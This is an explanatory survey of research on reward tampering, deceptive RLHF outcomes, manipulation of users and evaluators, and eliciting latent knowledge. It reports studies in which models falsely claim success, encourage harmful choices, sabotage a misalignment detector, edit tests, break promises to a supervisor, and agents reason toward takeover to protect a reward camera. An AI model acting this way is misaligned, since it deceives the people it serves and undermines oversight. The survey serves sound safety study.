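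The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower real value than the policy that is best, so its apparent value minus its real value is larger. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so that policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation combined with a higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation combined with a lower real value is called overjustification.

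The gap would close if the evaluator knew exactly which policy had produced the log and reasoned perfectly, because they would then expect the hidden errors. Otherwise, developers could build the evaluator's beliefs into the training method. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the two examples. Standard training missed the best policy in all four, and the adjusted method found it in three, once by luck. However, a successful installation gives the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so no number of comparisons between logs can reveal that the evaluator values the two cases differently. The method also requires the developers to know what the evaluator believes, but in a complex environment people don't form beliefs about everything that might have happened.

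### A disputed experiment on misleading people

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the problem with human evaluators. Their models answered questions about long stories by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The models also wrote programs, for which the reward depended on the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues reported that a standard training process, not designed to produce this effect, made the models better at convincing people but not better at the tasks.

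Researchers who later inspected the code disputed the word "standard". In the story task, the reward model scored each argument without seeing the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the story. When the researchers had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, about 88% of the training cases no longer contained enough information to settle the question, so the model could only guess.

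The critics then re-ran one version of the story task with full stories, a newer model that could process them, and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, while the original model had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. When the critics shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell back to about chance. However, the original pattern, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return, so it depended on the choice of model or prompt as well as on the missing text. The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were missing their endings, but they did not retrain models on that task.

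Wen and colleagues replied that they had used flawed reward models deliberately, because people with limited time cannot check a long article for every answer they judge. They said they had never prompted, trained or rewarded the models to deceive humans, and that training software commonly cuts off long inputs. The critics answered that the paper had mentioned none of these choices.

Both sides have a point. The experiment fits Lang and colleagues' model well, because a judge who cannot see the story can reward an answer only for how true it seems. For the same reason, the result is poor evidence of how often RLHF misleads people when the judge has the relevant text. It also matters that the story model usually had no correct answer to conceal, whereas the agent that hides an error message has seen the error.

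### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Developers can also train a system on its users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with other language models playing the users. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, kept those with the best and worst ratings, trained the chatbot to produce more like the best and fewer like the worst, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

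In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book a restaurant table, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The trained chatbot said it had made the reservation. This repeats the earlier example of the hidden error message, and the user's standards do not change. Sometimes the chatbot also tried to talk the user out of the booking.

In another setting, the chatbot influenced what the user did, which affected the later rating. A simulated transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip a day's dose of anti-rejection medicine. The chatbot encouraged it, and the patient skipped the dose and later reported feeling liberated.

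Some simulated users wanted approval for harmful plans from the start, and the chatbot learned to give it. Even when such users made up only 2% of the total, it learned to recognise them from the conversation and gave everyone else sensible advice. An evaluator who sampled conversations at random would seldom see the problem. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often showed no increase. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

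Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated ratings do not represent users in general, but argue that the ratings are plausible for a minority. The experiment supports the claim that a model can learn through training to find such users if they exist, but it does not estimate how many there are.

### Preferences that the agent can influence

Williams and colleagues list malleable emotions, beliefs and preferences among the weaknesses that an AI system could exploit, citing Carroll and colleagues (2024). Hibbard showed with formulas that an agent may be able to raise a score by altering the person who gives it. In Everitt and Hutter's notation, a user with tastes $\Theta^R_t$ at time $t$ gives the rating $R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$.

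Suppose a reader gives long articles 6 points and short video clips 4. A recommendation service could supply articles and collect 6 points a day. It could also spend a month feeding the reader clips until their tastes shift, after which clips get 9 points and articles 3. The three relevant ratings are

$$R(\text{articles}; \Theta_{\text{now}}) = 6, \quad R(\text{clips}; \Theta_{\text{now}}) = 4, \quad R(\text{clips}; \Theta_{\text{later}}) = 9.$$

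A service that maximises ratings as they come in will change the reader's tastes if it plans far enough ahead. The reader will then sincerely give a 9 and see the change as a gain, even though their rating by today's tastes would have dropped from 6 to 4.

Deceptive inflation cannot describe this case, because measuring overestimation requires comparing an appearance with a single true value $G$, and here each set of tastes has its own true value. This is the wall example with an agent that alters everyone's eyes. Everitt and Hutter mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to get more "likes", but they do not present it as established.

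### When the agent's outputs train its judge

In RLHF, an agent can indirectly change the reward model that evaluates it, because the reward model learns from comparisons between the agent's own outputs. Each comparison records which output the rater preferred, but not why. Hahm and colleagues show that the reward model can therefore learn to reward a trait that none of the human or AI raters favored.

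They first trained a model, Qwen2.5-7B, to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, with 36.05% and 1.31%.

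Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs. When Hahm and colleagues trained the original model to maximize this reward, the share of its answers containing the keyword rose from 19.4% to nearly 100%.

They got similar results for nine other biases, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and arguments for the model's self-preservation. For these they used a simpler method, in which the model writes several answers and the reward model picks the best. With this method, even a slight difference in quality between biased and unbiased answers raised the keyword's frequency from 11.0% to 33.2%. When there was no difference, the frequency did not rise.

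A better reward model does not fully solve the problem. Four outside reward models preferred answers without the keyword when the content was similar, but they still picked more answers with it because the model's good answers were the ones that contained it. Training other models with a reward model built on the corrupted data also raised their keyword rates, from 10.0% to 21.4% for an ordinary Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% for a Llama-3.2-3B. Retraining the reward model over five rounds eventually suppressed the bias but also slowed the improvement in quality.

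The name "alignment tampering" suggests that the model acts more deliberately than it does in the experiment. Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and bias themselves, and the model doesn't need to know it is being trained. They say it is an open question whether such links arise in normal training.

A milder, related problem has arisen by accident. Rogero recounts that OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and that it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures. Models learned to mention these creatures, OpenAI trained later models on those models' outputs, and the mentions became more frequent. The bias began in the reward model in this case, but the loop through the training data is similar.

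### How firmly people hold their preferences

These methods all assume that evaluators have preferences that the training process can record. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how stable such preferences are. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one the person had chosen.

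Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer with Venus as the morning star, then praised the swapped-in answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

The swap came after the choice, so an ordinary data-collection system would already have stored the right label. The experiment shows how loosely people hold a preference between two unfamiliar texts. Wu also cites earlier studies in which the effect lasted. People who had defended a swapped choice between faces carried it over to later choices, and secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.

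AI judges have a different weakness. Wu calmly told fifteen language models that they had chosen the other answer. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. Some seem to have checked their earlier reasoning, because when Wu left only the choice visible, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When openly pressured to change their minds, the models did so far more often, at a median rate of 91.4%.

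Wu then reversed labels at random to test how unreliable labels affect a reward model. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers for a small reward model, and it took 32.6% for a larger one. But reversing 10% lowered the small model's accuracy, which developers usually check, by only 0.9 percentage points. Errors did much more damage when Wu concentrated them on close calls, where preferences are probably easiest to influence. Wu did not measure how many labels change in practice because of how the question is asked, so the size of the problem in real training data is unknown.

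### Manipulation and teaching

Teachers also change what people believe, and often what they want. Forbidding an AI system to influence its users would therefore remove most of its usefulness, so designers need some way to distinguish teaching from manipulation. Byrnes (2026) argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that there may be no clean definition of the difference.

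Byrnes begins with how people ordinarily use the word "manipulation". If Bob lies about what a button does and someone presses it, people trace the press back to Bob's will instead of the presser's. This treats a person's will as uncaused, although every desire has causes, such as hormones, upbringing and things other people said. Byrnes expects that the better an AI system can predict how a person will respond, the less the idea of an uncaused will can guide its behaviour. People also tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't, so a system with goals of its own could keep steering people while classing everything it did as counsel.

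Byrnes considers several possible definitions. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, has suggested, as a stopgap, penalising any change in a person's values from what they would be if the AI did nothing. Byrnes objects that plain facts also change what people want, though he later said he might have overstated this. Another standard is what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions, but that may have no definite answer, and Byrnes knows of no way to train a system to aim at it. A system could also be indifferent to what the person ends up believing, but Byrnes thinks it could not then explain anything difficult, because a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands. A system could instead learn people's own judgements of which influences are acceptable, but it might then gradually shift those judgements.

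One reply defines a central case, deception, without mentioning free will. A system deceives someone if it communicates falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give them false beliefs, and they then act on those beliefs in a way that serves the system's preferences. This seems right, and Lang and colleagues take a similar approach quantitatively. But the definition covers only misled judges, so it leaves out the recommendation service, which never told its reader anything false.

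Another commenter said that therapy and coaching seem to be clear cases, because people consent to them in order to change. The reply was that some people who consent to therapy later feel that the therapist manipulated them, so consent in advance does not settle the matter.

A more developed reply uses the *reflection principle* of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. People normally expect their future opinions to be better informed than their present ones, and are willing to defer to them. They make exceptions for opinions they would form when drunk or after being systematically misled. Many people refuse heroin even though they know that trying it would make them want more, because they don't regard that change of mind as *legitimate*. This gives a reason to favor the reader's present tastes over later ones if the reader would reject the process that changed them. The commenter conceded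 that what makes a process legitimate is still a big question, probably as complicated as human values. Byrnes found the word "legitimate" helpful but did not think it supplied the missing definition.

Others thought that people could decide case by case what counts as manipulation. A user could tell the system to avoid anything the user would consider manipulative and to report borderline cases. The objection to this uses the example of a system whose objective is a future full of pink ponies. The system might find a series of conversations in which the user never objects to any step, although the user today would be appalled by the series as a whole. If each step is judged by the user as changed by the earlier steps, the system can thereby change what the user objects to.

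A proposal from the research organisation ARC, as a commenter describes it, is meant to prevent this by consulting many of the user's possible future selves. The system takes an action only if these selves approve of it on the whole, including those from futures in which the system acted differently. Suppose an advertisement would make anyone who saw it want the world full of paperclips. Most of the future selves never saw it, and they can ask what the world would look like if they had seen it, so they vote against showing it.

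The proposal gives less guidance when nobody is appalled by the change in values. Suppose one experience would make a person care more about cats relative to dogs, and no experience would do the reverse. If futures with and without the experience count equally, the person should end up about halfway between their current values and those the experience would produce. Somebody has to choose the weights, and other choices would move the person further or hardly at all.

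## What an agent trained on sensor-based reward learns to pursue

An agent has a motive to raise its reward by tampering only if it cares about reward. Everitt and Hutter assume in their diagrams that it does, as do Ring and Orseau in most of their arguments. But a real agent has whatever aims and habits its training produced. An agent trained with the apricot button might pursue the button press, the apricot, or something nobody had in mind, such as round orange things on plates.

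### A toy problem with hidden variables

In Yudkowsky's toy problem on Arbital, the variables $E_{1,t}, \ldots, E_{n,t}$ describe the environment at time $t$. The agent does not see them directly. It receives a complicated percept $S_t$, representing the camera picture, and a simple reward $R_t$. Its action $A_t$ and the current environment determine the next environment. The designers care about $E_1$, which is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise.

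At first the designers restrict the agent's actions. If an action is a list of numbers, for instance, they might clip every number to between 0 and 0.5. During this phase only the variables $E_1$ to $E_m$ vary and the others stay at zero, which keeps the reward honest:

$$E_{m+1,t} = \cdots = E_{n,t} = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; R_t = E_{1,t}.$$

Then the designers lift the restriction. Some non-zero values of the other variables now produce reward even when $E_1$ is 0, and the agent can get this reward more easily than it can supply apricots.

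Two variables are enough to show the difficulty. Let $E_2$ be 1 when there is a wax apricot on the plate, and let the observer press the button for either kind of apricot.

| Phase | $E_1$ (apricot) | $E_2$ (wax) | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unrestricted | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The goals "make $E_1$ equal 1" and "make $R$ equal 1" differ only in the last row, which never occurs in the restricted phase. Write $G_E$ and $G_R$ for the hypotheses that the apricot or the reward itself is the goal, and $D$ for the data from that phase. Both hypotheses predict the same data, so by Bayes' rule

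$$\frac{P(G_E \mid D)}{P(G_R \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid G_E)}{P(D \mid G_R)} \cdot \frac{P(G_E)}{P(G_R)} = \frac{P(G_E)}{P(G_R)}.$$

Training on a million more apricots would not change this ratio. Which goal the agent acquires depends on what the learning method favours before training, and with neural networks nobody sets that preference deliberately.

Yudkowsky expects current methods to produce an agent that supplies apricots at first and later switches to wax, which is easier. We could not tell from the switch alone what the agent had wanted. It might have pursued reward all along, or it might have wanted apricots until it came across the wax by accident and further training changed its aim.

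Arbital counts the problem as solved only if the agent uses its wider range of actions to supply apricots more effectively. This rules out freezing the agent after the first phase or attaching it to some part of the percept that happens to match $E_1$. The second approach fails because a capable agent could put a television screen in front of any sensor.

One approach adds a second signal, $Q$, that marks when the agent has obtained reward in a fake way. The designers widen the agent's range of actions several times with $Q$ switched on, then switch $Q$ off and widen the range again. Yudkowsky thinks that even if the agent kept avoiding new fakes, it might have learned only not to interfere with its own signals. If somebody else interfered with the button, the agent might stop supplying apricots. Yudkowsky would have more confidence in a method that identified the apricot as a cause of the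 agent's sense data.

### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

In the toy problem, the agent picks up a goal without considering alternatives. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that tries to find out what its reward refers to. They argue that such an agent can never separate the reward message from what the message is about. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

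One example starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly indicates how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a program passes it to the agent as reward. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses that fit the agent's past equally well. In the *distal* model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the *proximal* model, it equals the number the camera reads.

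In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation), Cohen and Hutter explain how the agent could test the distal and proximal models of its reward. The agent puts a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.3 and the paper shows 1, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.3 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it drops the distal model and from then on tries to control what the camera sees.

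No experiment can favour the box in the same way, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. The designers might add a button for marking a reward as a mistake, but the agent can then adopt the model that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen says that such corrections make the proximal model more complicated, and that enough of them might lead an agent to ignore that model from the start. Nobody has shown that this would work.

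The agent could also treat the incoming number only as evidence about a reward that it never perceives. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives a small formal example in which such an agent cannot learn, because no amount of experimenting gives it any information about which of two hypotheses is correct.

Cohen objects to calling this "specification gaming" because the term suggests that more careful designers could have avoided the problem, but the box is already a perfect measure.

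### Six assumptions, and how to deny them

The argument that this ends in disaster needs six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
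4. Experiments cost it little.
5. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, some of them would let it take over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win.

The first four imply that the agent runs the test and ends up with the proximal model. The last two imply that it then takes control from people who would interfere. Cohen and Hutter expect it to use all the energy it can get to protect the camera, because some risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or humans always remains.

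Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a chess program. "I get reward for winning at chess" is a much simpler model than one with a planet, a computer and a physical device that evaluates the game. The fourth fails for a *myopic* agent, which cares only about its next few rewards. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a test costs $c$ points of reward, the agent gives the proximal model a probability of $p$, and confirming that model would let it gain $g$ extra points on each of its remaining $T$ steps. The test is worthwhile if

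$$p\,g\,T > c.$$

With $c = 2$ and $g = 0.5$, an agent that gives the proximal model a 1% chance should run the test if it has more than 400 steps left. At one chance in a billion, it would need more than four billion steps. Designers can therefore discourage the test by lowering $p$ or shortening $T$, though Cohen warns that an agent with a deadline might tamper with the clock.

Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, so that assumption does not always have to hold. Another of his proposals is a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst prediction among its plausible models and so tends to avoid anything new. Designers could violate the fifth assumption by sealing a human operator in a room with a myopic agent that cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens. The agent might still manipulate the operator, but it would have no reason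 to influence what the operator does outside.

The first assumption seems most likely to hold for agents that have to work out new tasks as they go. But the argument also depends on the agent's aim being "reward, whatever that turns out to be". If an agent simply wanted the world to be good, it would learn something about its camera from the sheet of paper and have no reason to change its aim.

### Reward as a cause of goals

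The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argues in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents will usually be of this second kind. In the training methods Turner considers, reward changes the agent's network by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and those computations need not be about reward. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" so that people don't assume the agent must like it.

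Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements at the time, so the presses strengthen its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. If it pressed the button itself, it would train itself to press buttons, and the rubbish would stay on the floor. That would be a bad plan given the robot's existing aims. Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand this, because an accidental press early in training would reinforce pressing.

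A robot like this might still seize the button. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says it would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. People watching could easily mistake this for a desire for reward.

A common objection is that training should produce agents that seek reward, because it selects agents for high reward. Turner replies that selection favours everything correlated with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their main aim.

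In the interview, Cohen answers that evolution is slow and responds only to what has happened, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test the agent on imagined situations and correct it before they arise. Cohen also doubts that an agent that isn't trying to collect reward could collect far more of it than any person. An agent that faces one new video game after another has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it can interfere with that observation.

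This reply is convincing for agents that must discover their goals during a task, but less so for a robot that always collects rubbish. For the robot, Cohen and Turner partly describe the same thing in different words. Others would say that a chess program just wants to win, while Cohen says that it believes reward comes from winning. He prefers his wording because it draws attention to the strong built-in preference such an agent needs.

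What an agent pursues also depends on the training method. Turner later limited the essay's claim to model-free policy gradient methods, and accepts that AIXI, the theoretical agent behind Ring and Orseau's models, would maximise reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records that the writer gwern disagreed more broadly, arguing that many reinforcement learning algorithms do have reward as their target.

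### The button and the wire

Byrnes describes an agent that ends up between these two positions. It gets a reward of 1 whenever someone presses a button on the wall, and a wire behind the wall carries the signal. The agent will probably come to want the button pressed, and will take control of the button if it can. But it won't necessarily break open the wall and short the wire, even if it understands the wiring perfectly.

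In the *actor-critic* designs that Byrnes studies, the reward function scores what has happened, and a learned *value function* estimates how good a plan would be. The agent chooses plans using the value function, and the reward function corrects those estimates only after the agent acts. Pressing the button has always come just before reward, so the value function rates it highly. The agent has never shorted the wire, so nothing has raised the value of that plan. The agent may even rate the plan as bad, because shorting the wire would destroy the button's connection and change what the agent cares about. If it did short the wire once, the reward would update the value function and the agent would become hooked. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they understand exactly how it works.

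A reader replied that this arrangement looks fragile, because a very simple agent might be satisfied with a video of the button being pressed, a cleverer one would want the real button, and one slightly cleverer still would want the wire. Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning would lose interest in the video because no reward follows it, and would not be attracted to the wire until it had tried it. This answer covers agents that choose deliberately, but not those that short the wire by accident or during random exploration.

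The button press is also not what the designers wanted if they cared about apricots. The agent pursues an intermediate step in the chain, so its reluctance to touch the wire doesn't stop it from pressing the button when the plate is empty.

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes two opposite ways training can go wrong. The agent's motivations can fit the reward function too closely, so that it exploits the function's errors, or too loosely, so that it generalises in ways nobody predicted. Stopping the updates early reduces the first risk but increases the second. He expects close fitting to be especially dangerous when rewards depend only on visible behaviour, because a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. Every undetected lie that is rewarded is evidence for the rule "don't get caught lying", much as the wax apricot is evidence for "make $R$ equal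 1".

### Reward from signals in the environment

David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a different source of reward in their 2025 chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Instead of relying mainly on human judgements, agents would learn from "grounded" signals such as costs, exam results, heart rates or energy consumption. A neural network would combine these signals to suit the user's request:

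$$r_t = f_\phi(g_{1,t}, \ldots, g_{k,t};\ \text{request}).$$

Here $g_1$ to $g_k$ are the signals, and $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust $\phi$ to correct any mismatch between the reward and those reports. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning from the signals.

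Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that an agent rewarded for signals such as step counts or hours of sleep can earn the reward without improving anyone's fitness. It could strap the step tracker to a paint shaker, or drug the user to increase their hours of sleep. It could also force the user to exercise and prevent them from switching the agent off. The paint shaker makes the tracker record steps nobody took, while forced exercise produces real steps and so exploits a poor choice of what to measure.

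Grounding therefore removes some errors of human judgement, but a tracker is still a sensor, and the user feedback that is supposed to catch what it misses is also a report. Byrnes accepts that for now developers can keep fixing such problems by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. He expects this to fail once an agent can anticipate the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding what it is doing. The paint shaker case also assumes that the agent maximises reward, and Byrnes's argument about the wire suggests that a trained agent may not. But an agent that had come to value the tracker's readings would have the same reason to use the paint shaker.

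### What exploited rewards teach a language model

Part of Turner's 2022 argument was that an agent that knows nothing about reward at the start of training has no thoughts about reward to reinforce. In a later essay, he withdraws this point for language models because, before reinforcement learning begins, they have read about reward and about AI systems that seek it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doubts that it will arise spontaneously. As evidence, he cites an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which a model modified its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, though training never rewarded those edits.

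Turner also distinguishes reward-seeking from the cheating that developers often see, such as hardcoding the answers to unit tests. A model may cheat because it is pursuing reward, or because training strengthened a habit of making tests pass. Even when a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

In November 2025, Anthropic examined how learning to exploit rewards during training affected a model's wider behavior. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when researchers asked the model to help write code for the study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming work.

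The researchers then changed the model's training instructions to present exploits as acceptable, a method they call *inoculation prompting*. The model still exploited its rewards just as much, but it sabotaged work no more often than a model that had never learned to exploit them. Anthropic's explanation is that the new instructions broke the association between exploiting a reward and behaving badly in general.

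This is good evidence for Turner's view of what reward does. If reward simply gave the model a goal, changing the accompanying instructions should not have mattered so much. The method has limits. In separate work on inoculation prompting, Anthropic found that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

### Testing whether models follow the grader

OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested more directly what a model is trying to satisfy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. A model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers tested cases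 where the two conflict.

They did this by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages stating that the grader rewards some feature $f$ and that another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. They trained a second copy on documents that stated the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce $f$:

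$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } \neg f).$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Naming an opposing party is essential because, in early trials with only one party, models inferred that users or developers must like whatever the grader liked. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because models often recognised that as a test.

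Most of the features were harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers tested four checkpoints from OpenAI's capabilities training of o3, all saved before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while the gaps between other pairs of parties changed comparatively little.

They then studied honesty instead of style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the job.

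| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In the right-hand column, OpenAI's leadership preferred task completion, according to the documents, so the late checkpoint usually went against its developers' stated wishes there too, by being honest. Its good behaviour seems to have depended on the grader. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed.

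Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap for one feature rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them.

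The researchers tested their method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an example in which a user asked one checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even outputs, and the model answered 4. It followed the grader's rule over the user's request, but it did not tamper with the grader. Turner's criterion for a reward optimiser is stricter. It requires a model to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied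 tasks, after ordinary training, and to try to influence the reward signal itself. Neither the o3 results nor breaking a promise to finish a job meets this criterion.

The definition also leaves open whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, so it may not hold for models that have had safety training. Other models show signs of similar processing, though. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Anthropic also found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered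 its reward in training.

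## Detecting false measurements from inside the model

The monitor that detected awareness of a grader in Claude Opus 4.8 read the model's internal activity instead of its output. Researchers hope to catch false measurements in a similar way. Suppose someone tapes a picture of an apricot over the lens of a camera pointed at an empty plate, and a model has to predict what the camera will show. To get this right, the model probably has to represent the picture and the tape internally. Researchers might then be able to use those representations to detect that the plate is empty, even though the camera shows an apricot.

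### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) develops this idea with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. People don't know how to operate the machines, so an AI system does. Its main part is a *predictor*, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions that lead to a highly rated video.

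Some of the plans it finds will be too complicated for people to follow. A plan that stops the thief and a plan that lets the thief swap the diamond for glass will get the same rating if they lead to the same video. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all.

Developers would rather get the answer from the predictor, which is unlikely to predict a faked video correctly unless something in its computation reflects the fakery. *Latent knowledge* is information that the predictor uses but the video does not show. To extract it, developers would train a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can label the right answers only in situations they understand, for instance when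 a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. Developers hope the reporter will still answer correctly when the plans become too complicated for people to follow.

### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* looks up the facts in the predictor's own model of the world and converts them into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and converts them into "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Write $z$ for the predictor's internal state, $a$ for the actions and $v$ for the predicted video:

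$$R_{\text{direct}} = \text{translate}(z), \qquad R_{\text{human}} = \text{believe}(a, v).$$

| Situation | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, camera accurate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen in plain view | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, video faked convincingly | Not in the training data | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which people cannot label reliably. Training gives both the same score, and more labels for the first two rows would not change that. Similarly, many more apricots would not have distinguished between the two hypotheses about the apricot agent's goal.

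Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because training then favors the reporter that copies them. If misleading images cause people to mislabel 20 of 10,000 training videos, the direct translator's answers will differ from 20 labels, while the human simulator's will match them all.

One suggested remedy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a bad reporter that would still be rewarded. It uses the predictor's state as a random seed to pick a situation that a person would consider compatible with the video, then answers truthfully about that imaginary situation.

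Another approach is to look for answers that are logically consistent, so that "there is a diamond" and "there is no diamond" are never both judged true. But a person's beliefs about the vault can be consistent and wrong, and so can a simulation of those beliefs.

These counterexamples show that the training method can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues are looking for a method that works even in the worst case. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate directly, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

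### What the benchmark contains

Roger and colleagues built a benchmark to study the vault scenario experimentally. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements $m_1, \ldots, m_k$ and a true label $y$. In the simplest dataset, the text is a short Python program that starts with a diamond object in a list called "vault". Code for a "protector" and a "robber" then changes the list, and the last three lines print the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness and a description of the contents. The label $y$ is positive if the diamond is still in the list.

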